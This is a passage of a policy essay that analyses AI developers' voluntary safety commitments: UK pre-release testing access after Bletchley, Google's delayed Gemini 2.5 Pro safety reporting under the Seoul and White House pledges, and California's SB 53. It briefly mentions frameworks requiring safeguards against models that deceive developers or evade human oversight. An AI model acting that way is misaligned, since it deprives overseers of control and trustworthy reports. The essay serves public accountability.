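Journalists at the summit understood the deal differently. Bracknell News reported that the institute "will test" leading firms' new models before launch. The Inquirer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* described an agreement "on the principle" that developers' models should undergo rigorous assessment. In *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), UKTN could not tell whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* called it non-binding and noted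 that it was unclear which models would be tested, or when. A competent reader in November 2023 could thus have learned that the companies had made some agreement about testing, but that its terms were uncertain.

### What officials told Parliament

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave a fuller account to MPs on November 8, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said the companies had agreed to work with governments on tests for the most extreme risks before they released their next generation of models. He counted nine companies, while the chair's statement has ten because it lists Google and Google DeepMind separately.

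An MP asked Clifford whether the developers had agreed to provide full access. He told her that she would see in the statement from the second day that "they agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing" for extreme national security risks. The word "access" does not appear in that statement. Later, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether all the developers had "signed up to give access to their models". Clifford explained whom he had invited and answered that all nine "signed up". He may have meant that they had promised access, or only that they had joined the statement.

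Clifford had worked on the summit for months, so he may have been reporting what companies had told him and wrongly assuming that it was in the text. He also had a stake in the summit's success, which makes his concessions stronger evidence than his claims. He called the agreement non-binding and said that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although he believed they had entered it in good faith. He also said that Britain was still negotiating detailed access agreements with three leading laboratories, and that these were "hugely complex".

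The government soon dropped the earlier qualifications. On December 13, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies had "voluntarily signed up to that landmark agreement" to allow testing before deployment. She did not mention that the terms of access were still under negotiation.

### The older promise of "early or priority access"

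When Sunak spoke of deepening access that Britain already had, he was referring to an earlier undertaking. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei visited Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak got each of them to agree to give the government access to their latest models before release. In June he announced that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

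This is better evidence than anything from Bletchley, because officials had negotiated the wording with the companies. Unlike the press release, it was language that the companies had accepted. But the phrase "early or priority" is loose. "Early" suggests access before the public, while "priority" could mean preferential access after launch, and the "or" means that either might satisfy the promise. Sunak also did not say that the promise covered every model. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out within a week that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

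TIME reported that a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the testing agreement meant after Sunak had announced it. The government first asked for the models' weights, the parameters that companies guard most closely. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request when they realized they could run their tests through a chat interface. Officials then worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust the models to pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and that the testers would not enter classified information.

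Clifford's testimony fits this account, since he also mentioned access without logs and said Britain was not asking for full model weights. The two together suggest that by November 2023 the government had a real but unfinished arrangement with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta was not part of the June promise, so anyone who accuses it of breaking its word to the institute has to rely on the Bletchley agreement alone.

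### The accusation of 2024

In April 2024, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that neither had let UK AISI test them first. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March and had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Only Google DeepMind had done so, according to the Center for AI Safety, whose newsletter spread the story.

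Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He said Meta's "principal relationship" was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said that Anthropic was working with the British institute on how governments might do it. The newsletter added that people at other laboratories had cited the risks of leaked trade secrets and slower releases.

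Clegg's answer fits the chair's statement better than his critics allowed, because the statement left external evaluation mainly to the government of the country where a company develops its models. His answer would be stronger if the American institute had been testing Meta's models. TIME reported that in August 2024, four months after Clegg spoke, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before deployment. Clark's answer concerned practicality, and he neither confirmed nor denied that Anthropic had promised anything.

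In May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote in their *Third Report* that a refusal of access would contravene "the reported agreement" at Bletchley and asked the government to name any developer that had refused, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee's press release for the report left out the word "reported", so someone who read only the release would think the MPs had established the agreement's terms.

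In its fourth progress report, also from 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute wrote more modestly that eleven countries and leading companies, including Meta and OpenAI, had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". That wording does not mention a promise of access, although the institute would have benefited from one and had more reason than anyone to mention it.

### Was the story right about access?

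People arguing about the article online also doubted its facts. One participant had heard privately, from people at UK AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the piece was "very wrong" and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release. They said it was hard to be more specific because information about unreleased models is secret.

That is a second-hand report from unnamed people, some of whom worked for the organizations under criticism. But it doesn't necessarily contradict Politico's article. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and according to both TIME and Anthropic's own documentation, the institute tested it beforehand. A source who knew in the spring that such a test was coming could have thought the article badly misleading even if every sentence about earlier models was accurate.

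Later reporting partly supports the narrower claim that the institute had tested very little before release. In a 2024 profile of Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, Perrigo wrote that it had completed two such tests, one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other was probably on Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later reported the institute had tested before launch. If so, Politico was right that the institute had not tested Claude 3 before its release. The count could be incomplete, because the institute often doesn't disclose its work.

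None of this is evidence of what the companies had promised, and the participant who passed on the private remarks noted that the remarks did not clarify the commitments.

### Does silence confirm the government's version?

One participant in the online discussion searched for the text of the agreement and found only the chair's statement, which seemed to contain no commitment by any company to give UK AISI its future models. Another remembered hearing from many people in AI policy, including some at UK AISI, that the companies had made such commitments. In the comments under the newsletter, a reader suspected that people had exaggerated the promise as they repeated it. The newsletter's writer answered that there had probably been "some kind of verbal or handshake agreement", because otherwise the companies would have told reporters they had never made one.

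Failure to deny a claim is sometimes good evidence that it is true. American courts can treat such a failure as an admission, but only if the person heard the accusation and would naturally have denied it if it were false. The companies had heard the government's version, since Sunak had announced it to an audience that included them. They could also have answered Politico fully by saying "We never agreed to that." Clegg and Clark instead gave reasons why testing was inconvenient or difficult, which people do more often when they think they have an obligation.

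The weak point is the assumption that a company that had promised nothing would have denied making a promise. Suppose a company that made the promise would leave it undenied nine times out of ten, and a company that didn't would do so only one time in ten. Someone who began with even odds should then take the lack of a denial as grounds for 90 percent confidence that there was a promise. If the company without a promise would instead stay silent six times out of ten, that confidence should be only 60 percent. These figures are invented, but the second case is closer to the situation in 2024.

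The companies had several reasons to be tactful. Some were still negotiating access with the British government, and issuing a denial would have meant accusing the prime minister of inventing the main achievement of his summit. One participant pointed out that it is hard to correct a head of government politely through a reporter. Politico may also have received denials that it did not print.

The British government was quiet too. When Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to provide, it got no reply. TIME reported that officials thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonize them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can access, because of commercial and security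 sensitivities. Silence from either side is weak evidence for the other's account, because both were mostly protecting their relationship. If the companies' silence confirmed the government's account, the government's failure to complain of a broken promise would equally confirm the companies' account.

The companies' silence also doesn't establish which promise they made. They could have let the government's version stand because they had agreed to collaborate in general, or because they had agreed to give UK AISI every model before launch. After the exchange, the newsletter's writer came close to this view. He revised the article's opening paragraph and wrote that it would be wrong to accuse the companies of violating specific written commitments, though he still thought it likely that they had violated the spirit of an informal agreement.

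### Must a developer correct a false belief?

A second argument is that even if the companies made no promise of access at Bletchley, they should have corrected officials and the public if they knew people believed they had. A participant in the online discussion argued that it would be fair to be disappointed in a company that had left the matter vague so that it could later say it never committed. He distinguished this from breaking an explicit promise.

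One objection is that people cannot acquire duties from what others make up about them. This is true of rumors, and a company need not search the internet for exaggerated accounts of its generosity. But this belief came from a prime minister's speech about an event the company had attended, and a minister then repeated it in writing to Parliament. A company that does not correct such a record is allowing others to use its name.

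The companies also had something to gain. When MPs asked Donelan why the government was not bringing forward an AI bill, she cited the "landmark agreement" on testing as one of its achievements without legislation. She gave other reasons for waiting, including the risk that a bad law would hold back innovation, so the agreement probably wasn't the deciding factor. Still, the government was using the companies' cooperation as a reason to leave them unregulated for now. If the companies knew the government was relying on a firmer promise than they had given, staying silent was worse than impolite.

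It is less clear that the government itself misunderstood the agreement. Clifford told MPs that it was non-binding and that access terms were still open, so he knew both. The companies may have been correcting any misunderstanding where it mattered, in the negotiations. Outsiders who knew only the speech and the press release were the most likely to be misled.

So the companies had a limited duty to correct the record. Each could have published a sentence stating what access it had agreed to give, without disclosing any secrets or contradicting Sunak by name. A company that didn't do so can be criticized for leaving people misinformed, but not for breaking a promise, since nobody had made one.

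### How much the companies promised

The companies almost certainly joined a voluntary agreement to collaborate with governments on testing. The chair's statement lists them, none is known to have objected, and the institute described the agreement in much the same terms.

The companies probably also gave the British side some assurance that governments could test their next generation of models before release, though this is far from certain. Sunak, Clifford and Scully all reported something like this within a week, and inventing it would have been very risky while the companies' leaders were still in the news. But all three spoke for the same government, and none of them published a company's exact words. The scope of the assurance was also unclear. Clifford expected the next generation to cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, so it is debatable whether a model like Claude 3 counted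 as next-generation.

The evidence does not support the strongest version of the claim, that every company promised to give UK AISI each new model before launch. The chair's statement contains no such promise. The government's reply to the MPs was published in January 2025, fourteen months after Bletchley, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *1st Special Report* (2025). According to the law firm Wiggin, the government reported that work was continuing to secure access agreements with developers.

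The access that companies have given since then cannot fill the gap either. The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, work that Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described as "voluntary collaboration". In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Companies may give access because the institute's tests are useful to them. The disagreement over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 concerned other promises.

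The strength of the 2024 accusation therefore varies by company. OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted the words "early or priority access" months before Bletchley, so a reader could fairly expect them to show Britain a major new model before launch. Anthropic apparently did not meet that expectation with Claude 3, though the wording was too loose to make this a clear breach. Meta had not accepted those words. Anyone can confidently hold it to the chair's statement at most, and under that statement Clegg could reasonably look to Washington first.

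## The Seoul promises to publish safety information

The full text of the Seoul commitments is public, whereas critics of the Bletchley testing agreement could never point to a text in which a company promised Britain access to its models. Even so, people disagree about what the Seoul signatories promised to publish and when. The main dispute concerns Google, which opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a safety report.

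The summit opened on May 21, 2024, according to *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government press release that announced the commitments. TIME and Fortune both placed it in February 2024 when they covered the dispute. Anyone who relied on that date to find news coverage explaining the commitments at their launch would search three months too early.

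### The wording

Four passages in AGORA's copy of the text bear on publication.

- The companies undertook to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, and to demonstrate how they had done so by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France.
- They affirmed their commitment to "current best practices". One of these was to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations," and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
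- In paragraph VII, they promised "public transparency on the implementation" of the six paragraphs before it. A company may hold something back if publishing it would create risks or reveal commercial secrets, and if that harm would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as its home government, "as appropriate".
- In paragraph VIII, they promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments," academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models. The explanation should also cover outsiders' part in judging the company's framework and whether the company follows it.

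Paragraph VIII lets a company involve no outside parties, but the words "if at all" mean the company must say so. Under Paragraph VII, a company may withhold commercially sensitive information only if the harm from publishing it would outweigh the public benefit, though each company makes that judgment itself.

The promise to report on models is the least detailed. The signatories took it almost word for word from the heading of a commitment that Google and six other companies had made at the White House in July 2023. They left out the sentence below that heading, in which the seven companies promised reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Mistral AI and Samsung had not signed the White House text, so they could reasonably say they accepted only the heading. Google could not reasonably say this, because it had signed both texts and in Seoul "affirmed" a commitment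 it already had.

### What governments announced

British ministers had described the Bletchley agreement in stronger terms than the companies' joint statement did. Their announcements from Seoul about what the companies would publish were, if anything, narrower than the Seoul text. In its May 21 release, the UK government wrote that the companies had committed to "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety". Sunak said they would provide transparency "on their plans to develop safe AI". The next day, the government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* stated that leading developers "will also now publish safety frameworks" before the French summit. Neither release mentions a report on each new model or the promise to explain the role of outsiders.

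Lawyers at Freshfields read the text in much the same way. Their *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* listed the safety frameworks and public transparency about the commitments as separate promises, and applied the French deadline to the companies' risk thresholds.

Many signatories supplied quotations for the first release, but none explained when a report on a model would be due. Tom Lue of Google DeepMind said only that the commitments would help establish "important best practices". Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, expected them to help the public "judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". His comment is evidence of what an informed reader thought the transparency was for. When a reporter asked the technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves",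 according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The earlier White House promise

The White House text is more specific about reports, and it still applied to Google in 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the commitments remained in place after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

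| Question | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What must a company publish? | Reports with safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing | A safety framework, facts about its models, how it is carrying out the commitments, and how outsiders take part |
| By when? | No deadline | The French summit for frameworks, no deadline for anything else |
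| For each model? | For "all new significant model public releases" within scope | Unstated |
| Which models? | Those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | Those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models |
| What counts as a release? | Undefined | Undefined, though companies must assess risks "before deploying" |

The scope of the White House promise depends on the word "current". If it refers to the frontier in July 2023, which consisted of models like GPT-4 and Claude 2, nearly every leading model since then needs a report. If it refers to the frontier when each model is released, only a model that beats everything already available needs one. Ee and O'Brien described the commitments in 2023 as explicitly aimed at frontier models, which fits the second reading better.

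When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House also changed the definition, replacing the industry's frontier with the most advanced model made by "the company making the commitment", as Wang and colleagues point out. A company that trailed its rivals would need to report on its new best model under the September wording but perhaps not under the July wording.

OpenAI relied on a definition of this kind in April 2025. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI has a reasonable case under the Seoul definition, and under the White House standard if that standard moves with the frontier, but a poor one if the standard is the frontier of July 2023, since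 it promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, itself a successor to GPT-4.

The White House commitments do not provide a clear test of whether a company has done enough, so Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the companies' own words. Seven of the questions concern public reporting of capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. None covers when a company published, because the original wording sets no deadline. They scored 16 companies on documents available by the end of 2024, so the results predate the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

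### Gemini 2.5 Pro, by date

- On March 25, 2025, Google released what it called an "experimental version" of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers could use it in Google AI Studio, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. In the launch post, Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, called the new model Google's "most intelligent" and gave benchmark scores but no safety results.
- Within days, Google opened the model to all its free users. It wrote on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", as TIME reported.
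- On April 2, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google did not answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated it.
- On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because the release was "experimental". (A model card is the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what risks it found.) Google would release such a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, then publish the card at the production launch.
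- On April 16, 22 days after the launch, the company published Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It listed the kinds of safety tests Google had run, with a few scores for matters like tone and violations of content rules. It did not mention outside testers, and Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon".
- On April 28, Google replaced the card with a longer one that gave results for dangerous capabilities and mentioned external testers without naming them.
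- In late June, Google published a technical report on the whole model family.
- On August 29, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of failing to honor the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organized their open letter.

Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that UK AISI and other outside groups, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested Gemini 2.5. But it said it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on March 25.

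### Did an "experimental" model count as released?

Google was already using the word "experimental" in its launch post, before people complained. It also told customers that pricing and higher limits for "scaled production use" would come later. A developer may have good reason to distinguish an early trial from a finished product, particularly if it expects to change the model before writing a full report.

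Doshi's explanation depended on the release being limited, but Google had already offered the model to hundreds of millions of people. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the parliamentarians wrote that when anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense." Most readers in 2024 would have understood "deploying" in the Seoul text the same way. Labeling a model experimental in a menu does not remove the risks that the signatories promised to assess. Google's position is even weaker under the White House wording, because this was plainly a "public release."

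Google's own documents also undermine the distinction. The April card covered the same model that Google had released in March, although it called the model a "Preview", which suggests a later stage. In a footnote to the May 9 version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google explained that the model previously called "Preview" was the one it now called "Experimental (03-25)". Google had therefore published the card three weeks after the launch without the improved version that Doshi said it was waiting for.

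### Google's best case

Google has better arguments than the one based on the label. The signatories set a deadline for safety frameworks but none for reports on models, and they could easily have required a report on launch day if they had all wanted one. Google published a model card about three weeks after launch and detailed results within five weeks. A company spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release, as paragraph I requires. Under that paragraph, companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so outside tests before launch are optional.

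The Seoul text did not give UK AISI a special right to test the model either. The signatories defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. British testers could take part as independent evaluators or as a body that the American government thought appropriate, but the text does not entitle them to access the model.

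Google explained in its May card why it does not run every dangerous-capability test on every model before release. It sets alert thresholds well below the levels it considers dangerous. If a model stays under that threshold, Google assumes that later models will not reach the dangerous level before the next round of testing. On this basis, its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it "confidence" that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to be dangerous. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks but did not specify the tests, so an inference from an earlier model could count as an assessment.

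OpenAI, another signatory, also took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025. xAI, which had signed too, released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by late August. One participant in an online discussion of the letter thought Google was among the three best companies at publishing test results. The participant preferred a deadline of a month after release, because a launch-day deadline could lead staff to rush the tests.

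### The charge of late reporting

Neither the Seoul text nor the White House text sets a deadline for a model report, so Google did not breach the wording of either by taking 22 days. But even without a deadline, a company that promises a report should publish it in time to be useful. Another participant in the online discussion argued that most people would take "publicly report" to mean reporting by the time of deployment, and that a company wanting two months should have written "within two months".

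The White House text supports that argument. The companies promised reports because "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use, and users cannot learn these from an unpublished report. The White House's introduction to the commitments described a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which included testing, outside testing and making the results public. The introduction explains the commitments and sets no deadline, but it makes a long delay hard to defend.

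On the best reading, companies should publish safety information at or close to release, with some allowance for the time it takes to write a report. Google narrowly missed that standard with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The delay mattered because Google later reported that the model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, though not the level Google considers dangerous. Free users had had the model for about a month by then.

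The campaigners' account is also too harsh in some of its details. The parliamentarians wrote in August that "only a minimal 'model card'" had appeared a month after release. They did not mention that Google had replaced that card with a much fuller one on April 28, or that it had published the technical report in June.

### The charge about assessment before deployment

In its background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI distinguishes breaches of the letter of the commitments from breaches of their spirit. It accuses Google of violating "the spirit of commitment I" because Google published its first safety report almost a month late and did not mention external testing in it.

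The complaint cites the wrong paragraph. Paragraph I covers assessing risks before deployment, and a company could do that thoroughly without publishing anything until later. A late report at most suggests that the assessment was unfinished. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, raised that possibility in April 2025, as Kahn and Nolan reported. He also suggested that Google might have finished its tests and chosen to hold back the results.

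The two versions of the card leave some doubt about when Google ran its tests. In April, Google wrote that it had held a range of evaluations and red-teaming exercises (simulated attacks on the model) "prior to release". The May version contains nearly the same sentence without those three words. By then the card covered two versions of the model with different release dates, which may explain the edit. Another possible explanation is that some of the tests took place after March 25. Google could settle the question by publishing the test dates.

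A stronger complaint concerns outside testing. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's June technical report, describes an external testing program that reviews "the most capable Gemini models, with the largest capability jumps". By Google's own rule, outside evaluation was appropriate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the program focused on a version dated May 6, and neither the report nor the model cards describe any outside test before the March launch. Google admitted that UK AISI became involved after the launch.

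If outsiders tested the model only after its release, their results could not have informed Google's decision to release it. Google can still rely on the word "appropriate", so this would not clearly breach the pledge's wording, but it would breach its spirit. That would be more serious than late paperwork, because the purpose of considering outside evaluations before deployment is to find problems while the company can still fix them or hold the model back.

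### The charge about outside testers

PauseAI alleges that Google broke the literal wording of only one commitment. It writes that Google "explicitly violated commitment VIII" by not stating whether governments took part in testing, even when reporters asked. In April, Nolan and Kahn had written more cautiously that Google was "potentially in violation".

The case for a breach is that Google had to explain how governments took part, "if at all", and the April card contains no such explanation. In the June report, Google added that it had paid the outside testers and let them design their own tests, and that they included "civil society and commercial organizations". It still did not mention governments. Five months after the launch, the public learned from a spokesperson's statement to a magazine that UK AISI had tested the model.

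Some parts of the complaint go beyond the text. The signatories did not promise to name their testers, so Google could comply by describing them in general terms. They also did not promise to answer reporters, although a refusal makes it harder to claim that the missing explanation was an oversight. Paragraph VII requires "public" transparency, but paragraph VIII does not say who should receive the explanation, and it comes under a heading about transparency "to external actors, including governments". Google could argue that it kept the promise because governments knew what they had tested. That would be a strange reading of a promise to explain the role of outsiders, because the outsiders involved already know their role.

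It is harder to tell whether a company owes this explanation for each model. Paragraph VIII refers to "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models and systems", which could mean the company's general practice. If so, one accurate description might cover several models. Google had described its external testing program in its Gemini 1.5 report, so it can say that it had already explained the process.

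But a general description is enough only while the practice stays the same. Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to UK AISI, which tested at least one before launch, but it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after launch. A reader relying on the earlier practice would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the new model. The best reading is that companies may explain their practice once but must explain it again when it changes in a way that matters. On that reading, Google probably breached the letter of paragraph VIII between March and August, though "explicitly" is too strong for a conclusion that depends on several inferences.

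In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google to name the government agencies and independent testers for each model and give the exact timelines of their tests. Their request for a clearer promise was sensible, but the Seoul signatories had not agreed to disclose this much.

### The charge under the White House promise

Nolan and Kahn wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly" within the scope of the White House commitments. This is hard to dispute, because the model was new, its release was public, and Google said at launch that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which suggests that it was significant.

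The White House text also lists what a report should contain. The April 16 card had no results for dangerous capabilities and little about adversarial testing, so it fell short of the list. The companies could leave out dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to publish, but this exception does not explain the omission, because Google published the results 12 days later. Because the text sets no deadline, Google can argue that the April 28 card corrected the shortfall.

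Google's longer-term policy is harder to reconcile with the promise. In April 2025, a spokesperson said the company would publish its more complete safety report "once per model family", according to Kahn and Nolan. The White House promise covers "all" new significant releases. The policy and the promise are compatible if every significant model in a family gets an adequate model card, but they may not be if a later model gets only a reference to the family's report. Bankston warned that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model.

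A company can also postpone a report by counting more models as part of the same "family". In the April card, Google promised the next technical report after the "2.5 series" became generally available. In June, it published one report for a "2.X model family" that included two versions of Gemini 2.0.

### The deadline for safety frameworks

The signatories gave a date for their safety frameworks but did not specify whether a draft would count. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, the month of the French summit, and later missed its own May deadline for a final version.

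A draft framework should count toward the Seoul promise only if the company was already following it. The signatories never wrote that a framework had to be final, and they expected their approaches to evolve, which favors xAI. But they were to publish a framework to "demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development, and a company cannot demonstrate what it has done with a policy it has not adopted. xAI's plan to finish the document three months later suggests that it regarded its policy as unsettled. Missing the May deadline was a separate failure, because the Seoul signatories had not set that date.

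The number of companies that missed the French deadline depends on how later signatories are treated. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of twenty signatories had published no framework and concluded that they had failed to honor their commitment. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, but only Zhipu AI was among the original sixteen. The British government did not add later signatories to its official page until February 7, 2025, and a company that joined shortly before the summit could hardly have written a framework in time. But the commitment still applied after the summit, and by November 2025 the late signatories had had at least nine months to meet it.

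A signatory could meet the deadline even with a document so vague that, as Stelling and colleagues found, readers would struggle to tell whether the company had kept its commitments.

### Reporting on new models in 2026

Companies now release models so quickly that the missing details matter more than they did in 2024. Google released four of its smaller Gemini Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Gemini 3.8 Flash came out in early September, three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. If Google had taken 22 days to publish a model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the card would have appeared after Gemini 3.8 Flash was released.

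It is debatable whether the Seoul definition covers these models. Flash models are smaller and cheaper than Google's flagship Pro models, but Google said that Gemini 3.8 Flash equalled larger models from rival companies on some benchmarks. The signatories did not say on how many benchmarks a model must match the most advanced models to count as frontier AI. In its 2025 technical report, Google wrote that it had not carried out external safety testing on its Flash models. If that is still its practice, paragraph VIII requires Google to disclose this for any Flash model that meets the definition.

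Some reporting duties are now law, but the American government still relies on voluntary promises too. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House in September 2026. The commitment focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether it had finished testing a model before releasing it. Outsiders still cannot tell this from the model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

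## Safety frameworks whose meaning is now a legal question

Google's critics could argue about what "publicly report" meant, but no law required the company to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers still write most of the rules in these frameworks, so whether a company broke the law can depend on how to interpret a sentence in its own framework.

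### What SB 53 requires

The strictest duties in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the law firm Steptoe, these developers and their affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Three of the law's provisions bear on what a framework means.

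- Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight.
- Section 22757.12(e) bars a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about its compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
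- Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

According to the definition reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The good-faith exemption covers only a developer's statements. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework might escape liability for claiming to have complied, but still be liable for not complying.

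### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. Altman announced that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, Fortune (2026) reported that day. Soon afterwards the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law. The group said the high rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or works against the developer's intentions, known as misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

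OpenAI published the requirement in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, in a table that matches each dangerous capability with a risk and a list of safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, one item on the list requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", as described in Appendix C.2 of the framework, for "large-scale internal deployment".

The Midas Project interprets the framework to mean that High cybersecurity capability alone triggers the requirement. OpenAI reads it as also requiring the model to have long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

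Under either reading, the line applies when OpenAI's own staff use a model on a large scale. Releasing a model to the public doesn't trigger it, although coverage of the dispute focused on the release. OpenAI has not argued that its internal use was too small to count, and described a monitoring system that covered all internal use of Codex through its standard tools.

### When OpenAI explained the clause

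The explanation appeared on launch day in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) (OpenAI calls its model cards system cards). In a note at the end of a section on internal deployment, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The framework's "intended meaning" was that the safeguards are needed when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

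The note came before the Midas Project's accusation, so OpenAI did not invent the explanation in response to it. But OpenAI wrote the note ten months after the framework, when the stricter reading had just become inconvenient. OpenAI also left the framework unchanged, so the note reinterprets the framework rather than amending it. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The April 2025 text was still in place in September.

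In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that the wording was ambiguous. Both claims can be true, since one reading of an ambiguous sentence can be better than another, but by calling the wording ambiguous, OpenAI concedes that the critics' reading is possible.

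Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

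### What the framework's text supports

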